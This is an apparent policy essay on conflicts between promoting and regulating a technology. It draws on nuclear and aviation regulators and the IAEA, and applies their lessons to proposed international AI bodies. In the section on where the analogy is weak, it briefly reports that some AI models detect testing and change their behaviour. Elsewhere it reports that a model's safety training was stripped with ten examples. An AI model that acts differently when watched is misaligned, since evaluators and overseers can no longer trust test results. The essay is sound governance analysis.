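From 1954, the United States Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside government were accusing it of neglecting reactor safety, and the oil crisis made politicians want one agency for all energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, handled research and promotion.

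After the Three Mile Island accident four years later, a presidential commission found that the NRC, many of whose staff had come from its predecessor, retained some of the old promotional outlook. The NRC became stricter after that, but it could still give weight to a company's finances. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner expense. Congress partly reversed the separation in 2024, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

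Congress made a smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people. It made safety the agency's highest priority and removed its duty to promote air commerce. The agency kept its duty to encourage civil aeronautics, so Biber could still cite it in 2009 as an example of competing goals. The legislators who settled the final text said they did not expect the agency's work to change and mainly wanted to address public suspicion.

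US airlines became much safer in the following two decades, but so did airlines in many other countries. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional committee found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their engineers in Boeing's favour. Changing the agency's statutory purpose could not end its dependence on Boeing's knowledge.

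The offshore drilling regulator that Carrigan studied, the Minerals Management Service, offers a more direct test because auditors examined safety regulation after its tasks were separated. The US government split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue after the 2010 oil spill. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the restructured safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. This fits Carrigan's view that combining these tasks was not the main cause of the old agency's failures.

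Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start, but kept its safety regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An Agency team reviewed the regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. The Agency's verdict shows that Article 8(2) of the convention, which requires effective separation of regulation from promotion, achieves little when reviewers accept separation on paper.

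Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, outside the industry ministry and with limits on staff returning to promotional posts. The authority has used its independence to require expensive new protection against earthquakes and tsunamis and, in 2024, to refuse to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. But in 2022 it emerged that its officials had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the industry ministry before the commissioners took up the question. The commissioners approved the change the next year by four votes to one, although they normally sought consensus. Of these separations, Japan's has the clearest evidence of a benefit. But it coincided with new safety rules and a loss of public trust in the old ones, so the new structure cannot explain all of the benefit.

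These histories overrepresent failures, because nobody holds an inquiry into an accident that a stricter regulator prevented. But they do show that an agency can still defer to the industry after losing its promotional role.

### The aviation agency that kept both tasks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) resembles the IAEA more closely than any national regulator does. Under the 1944 convention that created it, ICAO is responsible for both fostering the development of international air transport and promoting flight safety. But it has more authority over safety than the IAEA. Its council can add safety standards to the convention as annexes, which are binding on members according to some legal opinions, although a state may declare that it follows different rules. ICAO also conducts mandatory audits of how well all its members apply the standards. Findlay reports that members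 built this system by consensus over several years, and that by 2012 ICAO was moving to continuous monitoring.

Fewer people die per flight than when ICAO's audits began, though better aircraft and national regulators must explain much of the improvement. ICAO has a mixed mandate similar to the IAEA's but stronger powers, which suggests that the IAEA's mandate is not the reason its powers are weak. The usual objection is that reactors are too sensitive for outside inspection. Findlay concedes that aircraft cross borders while reactors do not, and that reactor designs involve more commercial secrets. But both industries depend on public trust, and an accident in either can harm people in other countries.

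Like the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) promotes an industry and sets safety standards for it, but its example does not show that a promoter can be trusted to count the industry's victims. Airline deaths are easy to count, so ICAO has little room to understate them. Deaths from small doses of radiation have to be estimated, which leaves more room for a reassuring figure.

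### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | What it would fix | Main cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend Article II | The legal duty to promote nuclear power | A fight over aid | Two-thirds of the votes cast at the General Conference, then acceptance by 120 members |
| Create a separate safety agency | One person leading both promotion and safety | Extra money, and less leverage from aid | A new treaty |
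| Leave health assessment to the WHO and UNSCEAR | Estimates of harm by a body with a stake in the answer | More staff for both bodies | Decisions by the governing bodies concerned |
| Adopt internal rules | Unclear scope, hidden dissent and conflicts of interest | Perhaps fewer invitations | Mostly a majority on the Board |

Any member can propose an amendment to Article II, and the Director General must circulate it at least ninety days before the Conference considers it. The Board comments on the proposal, and two-thirds of the members voting at the Conference must approve it. Two-thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures. Once accepted, the amendment binds all members, including those that voted against it, though a member that objects may leave the Agency. With 180 members, an amendment needs 120 acceptances, so 61 members can block it by not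 acting on it.

Member states often fail to act on amendments to the Statute. On 1 October 1999 the Conference approved an amendment to Article VI that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances as of June 2025. Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70, according to *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. That list does not include the United States, Russia, China or India. Only ten of the acceptances date from 2016 or later, and at that rate the amendment would take about another fifty years to come into force. The procedure can work when members care enough, since an earlier enlargement of the Board, approved in 1970, took effect in 1973. But the IAEA had fewer members then, and many governments want more seats on the Board.

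An amendment to remove promotion would take away something most members value. Findlay thinks the split between members who want aid and those who put weapons and safety first is a bigger problem than any conflict of interest among the staff. Some members already complain that the Agency neglects promotion. On the Statute's anniversary in July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) said that a "hyperfocus on safeguards" had diverted the Agency from its mission under Article II. It claimed that safeguards take most of the regular budget, but their share is 39 per cent. Iran has its own reasons to complain, because it is in a bitter dispute with the Agency's inspectors. However, the Group of 77 makes a similar demand for more aid, and it represents many of the members whose votes an amendment would need.

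Even Austria would probably not support removing promotion from the Agency's mandate altogether. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Was ist die IAEO?* (2026), Austria rejects the Agency's argument that nuclear power can slow climate change, citing waste, accidents and the link with weapons. Yet in a 2026 statement Austria praised the Agency's work on cancer treatment and food, and it helps pay for the Agency's laboratories near Vienna. A narrower amendment could end only the promotion of nuclear power. That might satisfy Austria, but countries that sell reactors or hope to build them would resist it.

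Even if the Agency stopped promoting reactors, a government choosing between a reactor and a wind farm would still have no neutral adviser. Findlay notes that the Agency has neither the mandate nor the expertise to advise a country on alternatives to nuclear power, and that no truly global energy agency exists to do so.

Willing states could create a separate safety agency by treaty, without amending the IAEA's Statute. Article III of the Statute lets the IAEA adopt safety standards as well as write them, so it could adopt the new agency's standards. Promotion and safety would then have different heads, and the person responsible for safety reviews would no longer give speeches about tripling nuclear power.

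The new body would be expensive for its size. About two-fifths of the €80.9 million planned for the Agency's safety work in 2026 comes from the aid programme, so the new body would need another source for that money or a firm agreement with the body that provides the aid. It would also need its own managers, who would add roughly €16 million a year if it spent at the Agency's rate of about 19 cents on policy and administration for each euro spent on technical programmes. The new body would still depend on invitations, so Japan and Belarus could have limited its reviews as they did the Agency's.

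**Leaving health assessment to others.** A promotional interest is most likely to distort estimates of the harm to people. The WHO and UNSCEAR could make those estimates while the Agency continued to help prevent accidents and measure contamination. The Statute allows this, since it only authorises the Agency to set standards and does not require it to publish death tolls.

The Chernobyl record suggests that having the WHO or UNSCEAR, rather than the Agency, estimate deaths from accidents would be a modest improvement. The WHO raised its estimate of the Chernobyl deaths when the Agency did not, but the WHO and UNSCEAR shared responsibility for the word "hearsay", and UNSCEAR might have given no total. After its staff cuts, the WHO could barely do this work without new funding. Both bodies would also need guaranteed access to the Agency's measurements, which the WHO's 1959 agreement with the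 Agency does not provide.

The Statute places the Director General under the Board's authority and control, and the Board decides most questions by a simple majority. The Board could therefore change the internal rules on how the Agency reports its findings without waiting for 120 parliaments and governments to approve.

A rule on scope could require every review to state on its first page who set the question and what the team did not examine. The 2023 Fukushima report would then have had to exclude justification from its finding that Japan's approach was consistent with the standards. Belarus would also have found it harder to present a review of site safety as an endorsement of the site.

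The Agency could adopt fixed terms for its safety findings, as it did for its weapons inspectors' reports in 2007. Those terms run from "consistent" with a state's obligations through "not inconsistent" to "inconsistent", with "inconclusive" as another option. Findlay suggests adding a rating of how reliable the evidence is. With such terms, the scientists of 1991 could have called the thyroid reports inconclusive. The Agency could also publish experts' dissents, and print the technical team's own summary beside the final text so that readers could see any differences. Technical findings can change during drafting. ElBaradei wrote that his reports on Iran usually went through ten to fifteen drafts. Critics complained that the external relations office had too large a part in them, but Findlay doubts that technical staff could write such reports alone, since the reports have legal and political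 consequences.

Rules on money and personnel would meet more resistance. Paying for all health assessments and safety reviews from compulsory dues would reduce donors' influence, but any budget increase needs a two-thirds vote of both the Board and the Conference. A recusal rule could bar a reactor vendor's former employees from reviewing its customers. The Board could also ask the safety department, rather than the nuclear energy department, to approve reports on countries preparing for their first nuclear plant.

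These rules would not remove the promotional duty or the need for invitations, and some governments might stop inviting reviewers if they could not control what was published. Board members with nuclear plants might also prefer mild reviews, even if they do not sell reactors. According to the Austrian Parliament's list, 15 of the 35 members in 2025–26 had operating nuclear power plants, compared with about one in six of the Agency's whole membership. But Article 8(2) already requires these countries' own regulators to be independent, so their governments would find it awkward to argue publicly against a recusal rule at the Agency.

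## What does the IAEA's experience imply for international AI bodies?

Changing the IAEA's mandate would require the consent of 120 governments. The founders of a new organisation can divide its tasks before anyone has a stake in the arrangement, and governments are now discussing new organisations for artificial intelligence (AI). On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework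 within a year* (2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that nuclear energy, aviation and medicine had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). National regulators did most of this for nuclear energy, so an AI framework on the same model would need national regulators strong enough to act on its findings.

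### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an international AI body modelled on the IAEA became popular in mid-2023, when Guterres, the Pope and several companies and academics called for one. Most proposals since then have borrowed the Agency's inspections but include little about its promotional work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the IAEA's safeguards the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally, and assesses no other part of the Agency's work. An AI body on this model would inspect data centres much as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants, and would have no duty to spread the technology.

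The IAEA's inspections of nuclear material, known as safeguards, are binding, while its safety reviews are optional. Belfield (2024) conflates the two in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writing that the IAEA monitors the safety of power plants to ensure that firms and states comply with agreed safeguards. An AI body that could inspect data centres for safety would therefore be much stronger than the IAEA is on reactor safety.

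### Proposals that join safety to sharing

Belfield is unusual in wanting the promotion as well. The paper proposes four institutions for "frontier" AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose models:

- National regulators would watch any training run above a threshold of computing, currently 10²⁶ calculations, or about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies would have to give notice, assess the risks, accept audits and test the model before release.
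- An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow in stages, from joint testing by national institutes to inspections of data centres.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let only states with a certified regulatory regime import the most advanced AI chips.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs itself.

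Belfield takes the International AI Agency's dual mandate almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA Statute, but replaces the aim of keeping assistance out of military use with the aim of preventing unsafe or insecure AI. This would make safety one of the organisation's objectives, which the IAEA's founders did not do. Neither text has a rule for which objective takes priority when the two conflict.

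The US-led partnership would make the conflict of interest worse. The same governments would build the most advanced models, control the supply of chips and probably have great influence over the agency that certifies everyone else. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. China would have similar grounds to reject the partnership.

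Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict other states' access to chips. This resembles the IAEA's original bargain, with chips in place of uranium.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) starts from the needs of poorer countries, most of which cannot train a frontier model but can download "open-weight" models, which anyone can run and modify. Gomes argues that restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards providers whom nobody monitors. Gomes therefore proposes combining subsidised access with chips that record how people use them, regional authorities that check the records and an international body similar to the IAEA.

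### Proposals that only check or set standards

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. As Belfield describes it, this body would certify whether a country's AI regulation met international standards, leaving the country to supervise its own companies. The proposal is modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, although that body also promotes air transport.

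Belfield also reports that a French government commission suggested a different division of labour. It wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a separate scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation to set binding standards and rules for auditing. The people judging safety would not have to defend the aid projects, but they also could not withhold aid to enforce the standards.

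### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The table compares the main existing and proposed bodies with the IAEA.

| Body | Promotion or access | Standards | Scientific assessment | Verification | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Yes, mostly optional | Yes | Yes, for nuclear material | Members' dues and donors | Operating |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | Yes | No | United Nations; split between dues and donations unclear | 40 members appointed |
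| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Discussion only | Discussion only | No | No | United Nations; split between dues and donations unclear | First met in July 2026 |
| Network of national AI institutes | No | Shared testing methods | Tests of models | No | Each government, for its own institute | Weakened by US withdrawal from joint testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, its first priority | Harmonises technical standards | Joint research | None announced | Unclear; China is the host | Founding agreement signed, not yet running |
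| International AI Agency | Yes | Yes | Draws on national institutes | Yes | Nobody yet | Proposal |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Access to chips as a reward | No | No | Tracks chips | Nobody yet | Proposal |
| US-led partnership | Develops the models itself | No | No | No | Governments and companies, if they agreed | Proposal |
| International AI Organisation | No | Yes | No | Certifies countries | Nobody yet | Proposal |

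The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025 to replace hype and fear with shared evidence, according to UN India. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", as quoted in *From AI to 'killer robots'* by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The Global Dialogue gives every government a say. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was meant for discussing possible rules, not producing a treaty, GDN Online reported.

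Ten countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to link their national AI institutes in a network. By April 2026, Rost called the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing.

China has moved faster. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry told Xinhua that the organisation now had 38 founding members, that China was the first to ratify,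 and that work to get the organisation running was continuing.

Its first priority is to help developing countries build up their use of AI, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which added that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on AI development. Its functions also include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a communications organisation of former Soviet states. The body is closer than any of the others to Atoms for Peace as Eisenhower's officials practised it. In both, a technological power offers help, hopes for influence in return and helps to write the standards for what it supplies.

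Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that much of the appeal of China's bid to set rules comes from the quality of its cheap, open-weight models. China also plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, asks whether WAICO's members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. This would not require bad faith, since a ministry whose engineers trained on a Chinese model will probably find standards written around that model convenient.

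### Applying the nuclear record

Whoever invites a reviewer can limit the review's scope, as Japan and Belarus did. An AI company can do the same by choosing which version of a model the testers see, and for how long. Rost points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, depends entirely on companies' voluntary cooperation. If a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The British government also narrowed the institute's remit to exclude bias and discrimination. An international body could at least publish every refusal, as the IAEA's staff at Zaporizhzhia did, and state in each report who chose the question it answers.

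The UN's scientific panel on AI does not help countries adopt the technology, much as UNSCEAR does not promote nuclear energy. If an AI failure hurt people in several countries, the panel would therefore be the right body to publish the headline estimate of harm. The Chernobyl press release shows the danger of letting a promotional body summarise someone else's calculation. But the panel would need a right to see incident records, most of which companies hold. Its independence would not guarantee a useful number, since UNSCEAR declined to give a total for Chernobyl.

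Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each, several times the IAEA's regular budget of €442 million. An AI body with a budget of that size could not afford to repeat a company's experiments. It would need donated computing power, perhaps from the company under review, which is a more direct conflict of interest than the IAEA usually faces with its donors. Compulsory dues would help, but the largest payers would still have leverage. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Late payments by both countries have strained the IAEA.

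The IAEA's Model Project suggests that a body can improve safety by offering equipment on condition that a country regulates it. An AI body might offer AI systems for hospitals or power grids on the same condition, and its advisers would also learn how those systems fail. These benefits seem worth some loss of independence. The argument is much weaker for judging frontier models, because helping a health ministry use AI does not give the body access to a laboratory in California or Beijing. It is weaker still for estimating harm after an accident, because the body might have recommended the system that failed.

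### A hypothetical case

Suppose an international bureau helps countries adopt AI and also judges whether the systems are safe. A health ministry asks it for a model to advise nurses in rural clinics, which handle two million consultations a year. The bureau's adoption staff adapt an open-weight model to the local language, supply the computing power and train the nurses. The bureau's testers then try the model on 300 consultations picked at random from clinic records and find no dangerous advice.

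Even if the model gave dangerous advice in 1 per cent of consultations, a test of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Having found none, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which allows for as many as 20,000 dangerous answers a year. To show with the same confidence that there would be no more than 100 a year, they would need about 60,000 consultations without a failure.

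The bureau could accurately announce either that it found no dangerous advice in its tests or that it could not rule out 20,000 dangerous answers a year. Staff who have worked on the project for two years and promised the same model to eleven other countries will probably prefer the first statement.

The ministry can also narrow the question by asking for tests in only one of the country's languages. A contractor might modify the model after the review, and the bureau's verdict would then apply to a system that the clinics no longer use. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

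Yet the bureau's closeness to the project helps it find errors. A nurse tells one of the trainers about two bad answers on drug doses for infants. A separate testing body that visited for a week might never have heard of them. The bureau's testers can now look for similar errors, and the bureau can withhold computing power until someone fixes them. If the model runs on ordinary servers, however, the ministry can go ahead without the bureau.

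A better version of the bureau would require adoption staff to report every failure to the testers. The testers would have their own head, funding from members' dues, and the right to publish without the adoption staff's approval. They would publish the ceiling of 20,000 next to the clean test result.

### Where the analogy is weak

An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how to build a bomb. Rost argues that judging an AI model is different, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Research that Rost cites found detection accuracy of up to 80 per cent. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous, visible equipment, which inspectors can monitor. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do,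 so inspectors would have to estimate the danger from it, much as radiation scientists estimate deaths from a measured dose. The nuclear record suggests that a promotional interest damages this kind of estimate most, which makes the IAEA's experience a stronger warning for AI bodies.

Governments sign the IAEA's agreements and answer for the plants on their territory, but private companies build most frontier AI and sell it around the world. These companies guard their secrets, often with government support. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for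 independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An international body that dealt only with governments might therefore learn little about the models.

Countries take a decade or more to prepare for a first reactor, but AI changes much faster. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. A standard that took five years to negotiate would apply to obsolete systems. National regulators have partly addressed this problem. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on which changes they can make without a new review. This works best when developers can foresee the changes.

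**Agreement about the risk.** Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. They are only half right about 1957, because that agreement concerned bombs and not reactor accidents. On AI, Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that frontier systems could threaten national security, and that testing will supply better evidence. The AI industry is divided. The Brussels Times reported that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

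AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, so no single body could oversee all of them. Hatz lists several of these differences but argues that an analogy can still serve as a warning or show why a policy that worked for one technology would fail for another. The lessons about scope, money and publicity are of this kind. They depend on how organisations behave, so they would apply even if AI and nuclear technology had no technical similarities.

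### Would states join a body with nothing to offer?

Most countries joined the IAEA for aid, so an AI body that offered only inspections might attract few members. Wasil and colleagues found that international agreements on dangerous technologies often use benefits to encourage states to take part. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, supports the peaceful use of chemistry alongside its inspections, and has 193 members. At the Barbados summit, participants called for both human control of frontier models and shared regional pools of AI chips. The World AI Cooperation Organization gained nine founding members in less than four months by offering help without inspections. A stricter body that offered no benefits would have to compete with it.

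Chips might be a more effective inducement than uranium was. Uranium soon became plentiful, but one to three companies control many steps in AI chip production, Belfield notes. Each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Gomes describes chips that would need a regularly renewed licence and would slow down or stop without one, so a state that left the agreement could not keep using them as before. But older chips will remain in service for years, and smugglers already evade export controls, in one case moving at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. States can also download capable models without buying advanced chips.

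The larger difficulty is that benefits may not attract the countries that most need inspecting. If an AI body offered help in return for controls, as the IAEA's founders intended their agency to do, its inspectors would go to the countries receiving chips and models, while the most dangerous systems would be in the United States and China. Neither country needs a training course or a share of a regional computing pool, so each would accept inspections only to be sure about the other. According to Hatz, one study in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were both vulnerable and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons, and that the major powers probably have not reached a similar understanding about AI.

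A verification agreement for frontier models could therefore begin with the few countries that build them, and would not need to promote AI. Poorer countries would still have good reasons to want access to AI and help in using it safely, and a separate fund could provide both. To keep the advantage of conditional aid, the fund could require independent testers to approve a system before paying for it. The founders would have to write that condition into the fund's rules before the fund had projects and clients to protect.
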